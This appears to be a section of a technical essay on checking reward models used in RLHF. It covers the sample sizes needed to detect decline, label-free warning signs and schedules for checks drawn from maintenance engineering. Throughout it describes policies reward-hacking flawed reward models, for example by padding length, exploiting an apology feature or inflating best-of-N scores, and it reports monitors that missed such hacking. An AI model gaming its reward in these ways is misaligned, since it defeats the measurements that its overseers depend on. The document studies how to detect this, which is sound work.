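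Where a program can verify answers, a lab can check every response without paying for labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned reward with the answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy was not exploiting it. Counselling and fiction have no answer key, so a lab has to check a sample of responses instead.

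### How many comparisons a check needs

A check can go wrong by raising an alarm about a reward model that is as good as new or by missing one that has failed. To limit both risks, a lab needs

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

comparisons. Here $p_0$ is the agreement the lab expects to measure when the reward model is new, and $p_1$ is what it expects when the model has just failed. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution. For a 10% chance of a false alarm $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.28, and for an 80% chance of detecting a failure $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With $p_0 = 0.78$ and $p_1 = 0.74$, the formula gives about 510 comparisons.

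This assumes perfect labels. If raters pick the wrong response with probability $e$, a reward model with true agreement $a$ will match their choices at a rate of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, true agreement of 78% is measured as 72.4%, and 74% as 69.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, which raises the number of comparisons needed to detect it to about 900. At $20 each, these cost the $18,000 in the running example. With 900 comparisons, the standard error of the agreement estimate is about 1.4 points if the labels are perfect and 1.9 points after correcting for 10% errors.

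The lab raises an alarm if the reward model matches the raters on 634 or fewer of the 900 pairs. The next table shows how often that happens.

| True agreement | Expected match with raters | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 72.4% | 10% |
| 77% | 71.6% | 23% |
| 76% | 70.8% | 42% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 63% |
| 74% | 69.2% | 80% |
| 72% | 67.6% | 97% |

An alarm doesn't prove that the reward model has fallen below 74%, since a model that has lost only two points triggers the alarm 42% of the time. Greater certainty requires more comparisons. Detecting 90% of failures with 5% false alarms takes about 1,700. Detecting a two-point fall with the original error rates takes about 3,600, or $72,000, because detecting a fall half as large requires roughly four times as many comparisons.

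The formula assumes that the starting agreement is known. If the lab measured it with a check of the same size, each check needs about 1,800 comparisons. It is therefore worth running one large check when a reward model comes into use, since every later check depends on it. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten pairs from one prompt carry less information than ten pairs from ten prompts, so a lab should normally use one pair per prompt.

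### How average agreement hides an exploited flaw

A reward model can pass this test while the policy exploits its errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses are worthless but contain a feature like this that earns top scores. About 2% of random pairs will include such a response, and the reward model will get those pairs wrong. Agreement falls from 78% to 76.4%, which still passes. But if the product uses the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, users will receive a worthless response to 47% of prompts, because that is how often at least one of the 64 will have the flaw.

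Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far this kind of selection can inflate scores. Suppose the errors in a reward model's scores average zero, have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and produce extreme values no more often than a normal distribution does. When the reward model picks the best of $K$ responses, the winner's score is too high on average by at most

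$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

Testing a reward model on random pairs of responses measures its typical error, but picking the highest-scoring response favors responses the model overrates. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected error in the chosen response is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n candidates, or about 1.7 for 4 responses and 2.9 for 64. This bound covers a search through a set number of candidates, and a policy that adapts to the reward model during training can exploit larger errors.

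The extra comparisons from the top of the score range are meant to catch this. In the example, about a fifth of the pairs in the top tenth contain a flawed response. If agreement there also started at 78%, it falls to about 62%. Testing overall agreement on 900 random pairs would raise an alarm only 33% of the time, while testing 180 pairs from the top tenth would raise one about 99% of the time. Running both tests increases the chance of a false alarm from 10% for each test alone to up to about 20% combined.

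Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why errors in scoring low-scoring responses matter less. In their simplified model of training, a response generally becomes more common only if it scores above the policy's current average. If the average is 5, giving a bad response 2 instead of 1 does little harm. Giving it 6 is harmful even if good responses get 9, because the policy may settle on the bad response if it writes it more often than the good ones. Some errors even help, such as underrating a mediocre response, which can stop the policy from settling on it before finding a better one.

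A lab can use this by asking raters to say what is wrong with each losing response and averaging the reward model's scores for each kind of fault. Training is likely to make a fault more common if responses with that fault score above the policy's average. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar test for robots. The researchers recorded robots before training and looked at how a learned reward scored one type of failure, handling the wrong object. They made predictions for nine studies, seven of them before training. The learned reward led to more wrong-object failures than the true reward in the studies where the test gave a warning, and to no more in the others. A person can label the videos for one such test by hand, whereas labelling a whole training run would mean watching 5,040 videos.

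Comparing the current policy's responses only with each other can also hide a flaw they all share, because no pair tests whether the reward model prefers a flawed response to a sound one. If the policy pads every answer, for example, agreement could stay at 78% while users grow steadily more annoyed. Some pairs should therefore compare a current response with one from the starting model or an earlier policy.

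### What benchmark scores predict

Agreement is useful only if it helps predict how a policy trained with the reward model will turn out. Public benchmarks provide the most evidence on this, because researchers can score many reward models and then train policies against those models.

Reward models' benchmark scores often correlate strongly with their performance in best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, in most of its six areas. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing among 16 candidates. Results for other benchmarks vary. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the original RewardBench's correlation with best-of-N results was between −0.4 and 0.4.

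A reward model's benchmark score only weakly predicts how well a policy trained against it with reinforcement learning will perform. *RewardBench 2* also trained policies against 17 reward models. Very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different base model from the policy's. Policies were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy's. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

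Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so unfamiliar benchmark prompts can't explain the result. They also tested a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when the losing response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better, which supports concentrating a check on high scores, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Another reward model stood in for human judgement in the main experiments, and a GPT model judged the policies in a further one, so human raters might have produced different figures.

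NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark scores. The policy raised its scores by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but response length was much more stable when it had 72 billion.

Some reward models write out their reasoning, and checking it may help measure their decline. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on the final choice weakly predicted policy quality. On one benchmark, a measure that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality.

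These studies compare different reward models, so they don't settle what happens when a single reward model gets worse. They do cast doubt on any fixed price per point of agreement, including the running example's $12,500 a week, because two reward models with 76% agreement may do very different amounts of harm. A lab should therefore test the policy itself alongside each check.

### Warnings that need no new labels

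Labs can also watch for signs of decline that need no new labels. A change in the spread of the reward model's scores may mean that it is scoring unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model whose scores varied much more on multiplications of large random numbers than on familiar material. Its training data was unlikely to contain such multiplications. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with several components and tracks how far the variation in reward shifts towards a few of them during policy training. This measure rose from 0.04 to 0.27 while the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark fell by 8 points.

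Training is supposed to change the scores, and a rise looks the same whether the responses are better or the policy has found a flaw in the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested how well a score threshold identifies responses that exploit the reward model. The chance that an exploiting response scored higher than a normal one was between 0.58 and 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. A method using features inside a reconstructed reward model reached 0.86 to 0.91, but it needed examples of the exploit to find the right ones. Giving the scores to an AI monitor may not help much either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), monitors that inspected each training step in a fixed way missed the hacking in three of six runs, and access to the scores didn't make them more accurate on the others.

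*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly scoring a fixed set of responses to see whether the scores drift. For an ordinary reward model, this has the same problem as the old test set. It is useful when the scorer changes, for instance when the policy acts as its own judge, as in DeepSeek-V4.

Disagreement among several reward models is another possible warning. Afrin and Shihab show what it can't detect. Write the score from reward model $j$ as

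$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the reward models share and $u_j$ is that model's own error. Subtracting one score from another removes $c$, so no amount of comparing scores can reveal a shared error. Reward models trained on similar data often do share errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes five exploits that a group of reward models failed to prevent because all of them scored the exploits highly. In one case, responses doubled in length. High disagreement is a reason to look at a response, but low disagreement isn't evidence that the scores are right.

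The most reliable warning is a reward score that keeps rising while an independent test of the policy stalls or falls. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping RLHF runs. A rule that used independent evaluations was right 98.3% of the time when it stopped a run, and stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), labs often skip the independent test or run it only on the final version of the policy. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) suggests tracking the gap between progress on the training reward and on held-out tasks, which shows when the two start to diverge during a run.

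Software faults can also widen the gap. *What Broke & Why* lists several, such as formatting prompts differently in training and testing. A lab should rule these out before it attributes the gap to the reward model. The independent test has limits too, since a mathematics benchmark won't show that the policy has become a worse counsellor.

Engineers can also reword a pair of responses without changing the meaning and see whether the reward model's preference changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the original RewardBench and found that even the best reward models easily lost accuracy. On mathematics problems, swapping the format of the final answers cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of task.

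Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate than the standard model in all four categories of the original benchmark, but a separate language model preferred responses chosen with it over those chosen with the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons. The result suggests that stability under rewording measures something about a reward model that ordinary accuracy does not.

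There is much less evidence that instability predicts decline. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that small edits can reverse the choices of leading reward models, but the researchers kept rewriting each response until the preference flipped, so the paper doesn't show how often ordinary changes in wording would do so. They suggest monitoring instability during policy training but leave that for later work. A lab that wants to try it should reword responses from the current policy at each check. It could use two measures from *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of reward models for robots: how often a paraphrase reverses the original verdict, and how often a set of paraphrases receives both a passing and a failing score. Stable verdicts wouldn't show that the reward model is accurate, since one that always prefers the longer response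 may pass every rewording test.

Any of these warnings is a good reason to bring the next check forward. None is reliable enough to justify postponing one.

### What to record

Suppose a check of 900 comparisons finds that the reward model matched the raters on 639, which doesn't trigger an alarm. A lab that records only "passed" loses most of the information it paid for. The raw match rate is 71.0%. After correcting for a 10% label error rate, estimated agreement is 76.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.5% to 80.0%. This interval is wide enough that the reward model may not have declined at all or may already have failed.

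The record should give the estimate and its interval, both overall and for the top of the score range, along with the raw counts and the label error rate. A lab can then redo the calculation if it later revises the error rate, which can change the estimate considerably. The same raw result implies agreement of about 74% if raters are wrong 6% of the time and 80% if they are wrong 15% of the time.

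The record should also state the check's chance of detecting a failure and its chance of a false alarm, here 80% and 10%. Without these, readers can't tell how strongly a pass suggests that the reward model still works. A $2,000 check of 100 comparisons with the same false-alarm rate would detect only 29% of failures, so a failed reward model would usually pass it.

If AI judges supply the labels, the usual confidence interval is too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested intervals that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time. With one judge and one wording of its instructions, they contained it only 78% of the time at 2,000 items, and less often as the sample grew. Adding items narrows the interval around that judge's answer, which may be wrong. A lab that uses AI judges should vary both the judge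 and the wording, and account for how much the results differ in the interval it records.

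## Setting the time between checks

The best time between checks depends on how much a check costs, how often reward models fail and how much damage an undetected failure does each week. A lab that checks every week spends most of its checking budget confirming that little has changed, but with only two checks a year it may train its policy for months against a reward model that has already failed. The lab's records of earlier reward models give a rough failure rate, but it has to estimate the cost of a check and the damage from a failure separately.

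### The price of a comparison

Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement cost about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model cost less than a cent. Prices vary widely for both, since comparing two legal memos takes more time and skill than labelling a one-line comment.

Crowd workers judging short texts are the cheapest human raters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), they labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each, and GPT-5.2 did the same job for a tenth of a cent. But crowd workers can cost more than their quoted price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" meant one person or several for 41 cents per example, but discarding the unreliable workers' answers raised the cost of each usable label to 93 cents. Students recruited locally cost less than that,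 at 69 cents.

Experts charge more, but they can compare two pieces of work quickly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single piece against a rubric took 4.73. The study valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, and the time of large-firm lawyers, who took part pro bono, at $1,000. At those rates a comparison costs $4 or $32. Some of the speed may have come from using length as a shortcut. The lawyers preferred the document meant to be better 67% of the time, and in a follow-up with the lengths reversed, about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing was associated with length.

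Medical labels can be far more expensive. According to *Metric Match* (2026), oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. If each comparison took two hours at that rate, checking 900 comparisons would cost $900,000, more than twice the price of a refresh in the running example.

AI judges can be expensive too. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling an example costs a quarter of a cent with a model that researchers run themselves and 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. In the same study, three crowd workers together cost £0.41 per example. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. A biased judge may therefore miss the same failure at every check.

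The running example's $20 is therefore towards the top of the ordinary range. It would suit long answers that need a specialist's attention.

### The cost of an undetected failure

A lab has to estimate the weekly cost of a failed reward model, and one way is to add up the losses it can identify. Suppose the lab spends $150,000 a week on policy training and would have to redo a fifth of it, a loss of $30,000. If worse responses also drive away 100 subscribers a week, each worth $200, the lab loses another $20,000. The total is the $50,000 a week used in the running example.

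When the harm comes from rare incidents, a lab can multiply their frequency by their cost. *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure* (Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, 2019) does this for a safety valve on a pipeline that carries a dangerous product. The pipeline needs the valve to close about once every ten years, and a spill costs $100,000, so a valve that won't close costs $10,000 a year on average. By the same method, a failed reward model that let through one $2.5 million incident every 50 weeks on average would cost $50,000 a week. But a lab can hardly estimate the frequency of an incident that has never happened, and for misalignment the largest possible loss is also unknown.

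Refreshes provide some evidence of how much each point of agreement affects users. After retraining the policy against a new reward model, a lab can see how much complaints, cancellations and other measures have improved, and divide that improvement by the points of agreement the refresh recovered. The estimate will be imprecise because other changes to the product also affect these measures.

The figure should include only harm that an earlier check would have prevented. If users would notice a flaw within two days and complain, the lab doesn't need a check to find it. The figure should also exclude losses from gradual decline before failure, because a check can reduce them only if the lab is willing to refresh a reward model that still passes.

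### The square-root rule

Suppose a lab checks every $T$ weeks. Let $C$ be the cost of a check, $\lambda$ the failure rate and $L$ the weekly loss from a failed reward model. Checking costs $C/T$ a week. A failure is about equally likely to happen at any time between two checks, so it goes undetected for $T/2$ weeks on average. Failures happen at a rate of $\lambda$ a week, which gives

$$\text{cost per week} = \frac{C}{T} + \lambda L\,\frac{T}{2}$$

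A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $-C/T^2 + \lambda L/2$, equals zero:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda L}}$$

In the running example, twice the cost of a check is $36,000, and the failure rate times the weekly loss is 0.025 × $50,000, or $1,250. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 28.8, and the square root of that gives a best interval of about 5.4 weeks. At that interval, the lab spends about $3,350 a week on checks and expects to lose the same amount to undetected failures, for a total of about $6,700. The two costs are always equal at the best interval, so a lab that spends much more on checks than it expects to lose between them is checking too often by its own estimates.

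The rule is approximate because it assumes the interval between checks is short compared with the reward model's life. An exact calculation for a constant failure rate gives 5.6 weeks, or 6.3 weeks if it includes the perverse saving from finding a failure later and so postponing the next refresh. In either case, checking every 5.4 weeks costs at most about 1% more than checking at the optimal interval.

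None of the inputs will be accurate, but the square root reduces the effect of their errors. If a lab's interval is $k$ times the best one, its cost is $(k + 1/k)/2$ times the minimum.

| One input is wrong by a factor of | Interval is wrong by a factor of | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 100 | 10 | 405% |

If the true failure rate or weekly loss is twice the running example's figure, the lab should check every 3.8 weeks, and if it is half, every 7.6 weeks. Checking every 5.4 weeks instead raises the cost by only 6% in either case. Even a very uncertain failure rate doesn't raise the cost much. If a lab had seen three failures in 120 weeks, the rate could be somewhere between 0.5% and 7.3% a week. The best interval would be 12 weeks at the low end and about 3 at the high end, and checking every 5.4 weeks would cost 34% and 15% more than necessary,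 respectively. But errors can compound, and if all three inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the direction that lengthens the interval, the extra cost is 59%.

An interval twice as long as the best one wastes exactly as much as one half as long. The weekly loss is the input most likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a lab is more likely to leave harms out of it than to count too many, so when in doubt, it is better to check too often than too rarely.

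The same rule shows how much label prices matter. The next table assumes that every check uses 900 comparisons and that every type of label is wrong 10% of the time.

| Source of labels | Price per comparison | Cost of a check | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, cheap | $0.01 | $9 | 20 hours |
| AI judge, expensive | $0.36 | $324 | 5 days |
| Human rater, low end | $1 | $900 | 1.2 weeks |
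| Lawyer at $125 an hour | $4 | $3,600 | 2.4 weeks |
| Human rater, upper range | $10 | $9,000 | 3.8 weeks |
| Running example | $20 | $18,000 | 5.4 weeks |
| Lawyer at $1,000 an hour | $32 | $28,800 | 6.8 weeks |

Cutting the price by a factor of 2,000 shortens the interval only by a factor of 45. Assuming equal accuracy also overstates how accurate some of these raters are. If a third of the lawyers' labels were wrong, which is a pessimistic reading of Yang and colleagues' results, a check would need about 6,000 comparisons to be as reliable, and at $4 each these would cost $24,000. With oncologists at $1,000 a comparison, the rule puts checks 38 weeks apart, which is nearly the reward model's average lifetime, so a lab in that position needs cheaper labels or a different plan.

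The interval is also valid only if policy training continues at a steady pace. If changes in the policy cause three-quarters of failures, stopping training cuts the failure rate to a quarter of its usual level and doubles the best interval.

### When the failure rate rises with age

The square-root rule spaces checks evenly, which is right if a reward model is equally likely to fail in any week. If failure becomes more likely as the model ages, early checks are mostly wasted and later ones are too far apart.

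Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan solved the general problem in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, restate their result and compare it with simpler methods. Let $t_k$ be the time of check number $k$, $F(t)$ the probability that the unit has failed by time $t$, and $f(t)$ the corresponding density. A failure between checks $k$ and $k+1$ means paying for $k+1$ checks and losing $L$ per week until the second of them, so the expected cost up to detection is

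$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}} \big[\,C(k+1) + L\,(t_{k+1} - t)\,\big]\, f(t)\, dt$$

Minimising this gives each gap in terms of the one before:

$$t_{k+1} - t_k = \frac{F(t_k) - F(t_{k-1})}{f(t_k)} - \frac{C}{L}$$

The time of the first check then determines the rest of the schedule, and a planner finds it by trial and error. A reasonable first guess is when the expected loss from an undetected failure equals the cost of a check. The first check was too late if any later gap comes out longer than the one before it, and too early if a gap comes out negative. The method works only for certain lifetime distributions, including those in which wear makes failure steadily more likely.

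Kaio and Osaki worked through an example in which a unit lasts 200 time units on average, a check costs 20, and each time unit of undetected failure costs 1. The best schedule puts the first check at time 123 and the next three after gaps of 77, 70 and 67. The gaps shrink because the unit becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

They compared this schedule with three easier ones. Their own extends the square-root rule by using the failure rate $r(t)$ at the unit's current age, which makes the number of checks per week at age $t$

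$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{L\,r(t)}{2C}}$$

and schedules a check each time the running total of $n(t)$ reaches a whole number. A method by Munford and Shahani spaces the checks so that a working unit always has the same chance of failing before the next one. A third, by Nakagawa and Yasui, chooses a late check and works backwards. The optimal schedule cost 95.11, and the three approximations cost 95.54, 95.39 and 95.13. The worst of them was within 0.5% of the optimum, and Kaio and Osaki recommend using whichever is most convenient. They tested only one lifetime distribution with one set of costs, but the square-root rule's low sensitivity to errors is a reason to expect similar results elsewhere.

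The difference between even and uneven spacing is larger. Suppose agreement declines as in the gamma process described earlier, with an average loss of 0.1 points a week and nearly all failures between weeks 28 and 54. Kaio and Osaki's rule then puts the first checks at about weeks 32, 36, 39 and 41. Checking every 5.4 weeks would instead spend $90,000 on five checks before week 32, when a failure is still unlikely.

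Few labs could safely wait that long, because they don't know the rate of decline so precisely and because reward models can also fail abruptly. Suppose abrupt failures happen once every 80 weeks on average, and add their rate to the rate of failure from gradual wear. The rule then starts with gaps of about 7.6 weeks and shortens them to a little over two weeks by week 40. A lab could use a schedule like this if it has records of several earlier reward models. Without such records, it has little choice but to space its checks evenly.

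### Checks that miss failures

All of these calculations assume that a check always finds a failure. The running example's check detects a reward model at 74% agreement only 80% of the time. If every check finds an existing failure with probability $p$, independently of the others, the lab needs $1/p$ checks on average to find it. The first comes $T/2$ weeks after the failure on average, and each of the others adds $T$. The average time to detection is therefore

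$$\frac{T}{2} + \Big(\frac{1}{p} - 1\Big)T = \Big(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\Big)\,T$$

and the best interval becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda L\,\big(\tfrac{1}{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)}}$$

Kaio and Osaki obtain the same factor for any lifetime distribution.

| Chance that a check finds a failure | Best interval | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.4 weeks | $6,700 |
| 80% | 4.4 weeks | $8,200 |
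| 50% | 3.1 weeks | $11,600 |

For the running example, 4.4 weeks is the realistic figure. It may be slightly cautious, since agreement usually keeps falling after a failure, which makes the next check more likely to detect it. But it is too long if the reason one check missed the failure also makes the next check miss it.

Kaio and Osaki also show that, at a constant failure rate, the first gap should be longer than the rest, because a new unit is certainly working while one that has passed an imperfect check may already have failed. In an example where checks miss 10% of failures and raise no false alarms, the first gap is 15.1 time units and the later ones are 13.4. This assumes that the unit works at the start, so a lab needs to test a new reward model properly before using it.

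False alarms also cost money. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the lab checks every 4.4 weeks, a reward model that is as good as new will trigger a false alarm about every 44 weeks, almost as often as reward models really fail. If the lab repeats the check after each alarm, false alarms add a tenth to the cost of checking, and the best interval becomes about 5% longer. Refreshing the reward model after every alarm, at $400,000 each time, would cost far more.

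A lab could also run smaller checks more often. Checking 400 comparisons every two weeks uses about as many labels per week as checking 900 every 4.4 weeks. But to keep false alarms from becoming more frequent, the lab would have to lower the false alarm rate to under 5% per check, and each check would then find only 40% of failures. The total cost would be about 9% higher. This comparison assumes that the lab judges each check by itself. A lab that pools the latest results with earlier ones would recover some of the lost information and find a sudden collapse in agreement sooner.

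### Scheduled refreshes as a backstop

If checks are unreliable, a lab can also refresh the reward model at a fixed age, whatever the check results. Cavalcante and colleagues study this combination for equipment that must work in an emergency, such as the pipeline valve. The valve becomes defective after about nine years on average but still works, then fails completely about a year later. The operator closes the valve at regular intervals, measures the leakage and replaces the valve if it leaks too much. The operator also replaces it at a set age, even if it has passed every test.

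The test is wrong 10% of the time for a good valve, 20% for a defective one and 10% for a failed one. A test costs $100, a replacement $2,000 and a year of undetected failure $10,000. A reward model whose agreement has slipped from 78% to 76% resembles the defective valve because it has declined but still meets the standard.

With the best combination of tests and scheduled replacement, test errors raise the total cost by 26%. Replacing valves only by age, without tests, costs 7.5% more than this combination, and relying on tests without scheduled replacement costs 9.0% more. These differences grow as failure becomes more expensive, reaching 8.4% and 11.0% if undetected failure costs twice as much.

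When tests become less accurate, the best plan is to test less often and replace the valve sooner. Without scheduled replacement, tests should be more frequent when they are more likely to miss a problem, as in the square-root calculation. Cavalcante and colleagues also find that reducing false alarms lowers the total cost more than reducing either kind of miss. A false alarm leads to buying a new valve unnecessarily, just as a lab that never confirmed its alarms would refresh its reward model unnecessarily.

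In some of the paper's examples, waiting for a second positive test before replacing the valve raises costs by around 40%. That result assumes no false alarms, so the second test can only cause delay. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a refresh that costs 22 times as much as a check, a lab has much more reason to confirm an alarm before refreshing the model.

Scheduled replacement helps these valves because older ones are more likely to fail. A lab would have to confirm from its own records that the same is true of its reward models before setting a maximum age for them. In Cavalcante and colleagues' calculations, scheduled replacement helps most when lifetimes are similar and adds almost nothing when they vary widely. The US Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (2003) describes how airlines overhauled most parts on a schedule until a study with the aviation regulator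 found that this prevented failures only in parts with a certain failure pattern. The DC-8 airliner had 339 items scheduled for overhaul, while the later DC-10 had seven.

### Fixing a tolerated share of failed time

Some organisations prefer not to put a price on failure. The Department of the Army's manual puts safety before economics, and requires maintenance to pay for itself only where safety isn't at issue. A lab can follow this approach by deciding what share of the time it will tolerate an undetected failure. If that share is $U$, the interval is

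$$T = \frac{U}{\lambda\,\big(\tfrac{1}{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)}$$

Maintenance engineers call this the failure-finding interval. For perfect checks, it is twice the tolerated share times the average life. The table below shows the intervals in the running example for checks that find 80% of failures. The last column shows the weekly loss from a failed reward model at which the square-root rule gives the same interval.

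| Tolerated share of time | Interval | Cost of checks per week | Weekly loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 weeks | $3,400 | $34,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 weeks | $6,800 | $135,000 |
| 2% | 1.1 weeks | $17,000 | $840,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 weeks | $34,000 | $3.4 million |

With the 4.4-week interval, the lab has an undetected failure about 8% of the time. Reducing this to 1% requires a check about every half week, which costs roughly $34,000 a week, or $1.8 million a year. A lab that believes a failed reward model costs $50,000 a week has no reason to spend that much. But a lab that insists on 1% may think the real loss could be in the millions, and it can use the last column to judge whether it really believes this.

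The calculation also works in reverse. A lab that pays $18,000 for a check and runs one every 13 weeks is acting as if a failed reward model cost about $5,700 a week. If its managers think that is too low, they should check more often.

Labels take time to arrive, and the delay can make a strict target impossible to meet. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowd workers finished each study within two days, while students took several weeks. A delay of $D$ weeks adds $D$ weeks to the time each failure goes undetected. With a 1% target in the running example, failures may last 0.4 weeks on average, or 2.8 days. If labels take two days, the lab has to start a new check almost every day, at about $118,000 a week. If labels take three days, the lab can't meet the target however often it checks. The delay doesn't change the interval from the square-root rule, because it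 adds the same cost however often the lab checks. In the running example, each week of delay adds $1,250 a week to the lab's losses, so it is worth paying raters a little more for speed.

A lab can also combine the two approaches by choosing the cheapest interval that keeps the risk within a limit. In *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues do this for a pressure relief valve on a fleet of ten Airbus aircraft. The valve fails once in 5,000 flight hours on average, and the aircraft needs it once in 900. A check costs $15, repairing a valve that fails the check costs $60, and repairing one that fails in use costs $150. The airline also wants at least a 79.73% chance of getting from one check to the next without an unscheduled repair. That requirement allows up to 1,700 flight hours between checks, but the cheapest interval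 is 500, so it makes no difference. In the running example, a 10% risk limit also makes no difference, while a 5% limit shortens the interval from 4.4 weeks to 2.7.

### Letting the last measurement set the next date

All of these schedules use only whether the reward model passed earlier checks, not how well it scored. A model that scored 78% at its last check will probably keep passing for longer than one that scored 75%. In *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection*, Truong-Ba, Rebello and colleagues use this kind of information to schedule railway inspections.

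The study covered 18 kilometres of commuter track in Queensland, Australia, divided into 182 segments. Every three months, a recording vehicle runs over the track and measures how far the rails have moved from their intended position. If the movement exceeds one threshold, a crew must repair the segment within three months. If it exceeds a higher threshold, the crew must repair the segment immediately, and the researchers count this as a failure. They modelled each segment's movement as a random walk with drift, and used data from all the segments to improve the estimates for each one. When they withheld the last three measurements from the model, 89% fell within its 95% range, so its ranges were somewhat too narrow.

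The researchers didn't know what a failure would cost, so they set their limit at the risk the railway already accepted, which is the chance that a segment just below the repair threshold will fail before the next inspection three months later. For each longer delay, they calculated the highest measurement at which the risk would stay within that limit. The table gives these measurements in millimetres.

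| Next inspection | Vertical deviation below | Horizontal deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 | 21 |
| 4 months | 11 | 18.5 |
| 5 months | 9 | 16.5 |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 14 |
| 9 months | 1 | 8.5 |

A segment that measures 8 mm vertically and 15 mm horizontally can wait five months. In 2,000 simulations of ten years each, the method saved two or three of about 40 vehicle runs, with the same number of failures. The saving is small because the worst of the 182 segments sets the date for all of them, and because repairs often leave the track far from perfect. A lab with one general-purpose reward model has one date to set. But if it sets a separate standard for each type of task, the worst type will likewise determine when to check.

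A lab's main difficulty is the quality of its measurements. A check of 900 comparisons has a standard error of 1.9 points after correction for label errors, nearly half the difference in agreement between a new reward model and a failed one. The next table applies the railway method to the running example. In that example, agreement falls by an average of 0.1 points a week, with random weekly variation of 0.3 points, and the lab accepts a 10% chance that agreement will be below 74% on the date of the next check.

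| Measured agreement | Next check after 900 comparisons | Next check after 3,600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 12 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 77% | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 76% | At once | 5 weeks |
| 75% | At once | At once |

With 900 comparisons, chance alone often shifts the measurement by a point or more, and a one-point shift can change the date by two months. A result of 76% wouldn't trigger an alarm, but it leaves a 15% chance that the reward model has failed. The larger check gives much more useful dates but costs $72,000.

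Using past data takes fewer resources, and the railway study did this by pooling its segments. If earlier reward models lost about 0.1 points a week and the current one started at 78%, a lab would expect about 77.6% after a month. A single result of 76% from 900 comparisons should lower that estimate only slightly, to about 77.4%. Using past data makes the schedule much steadier, but it depends on the current reward model declining like the earlier ones. After an abrupt failure, the past data would make the lab slow to believe a bad result. A sensible compromise is to lengthen the interval a little after good results and shorten it a lot after a single bad one.

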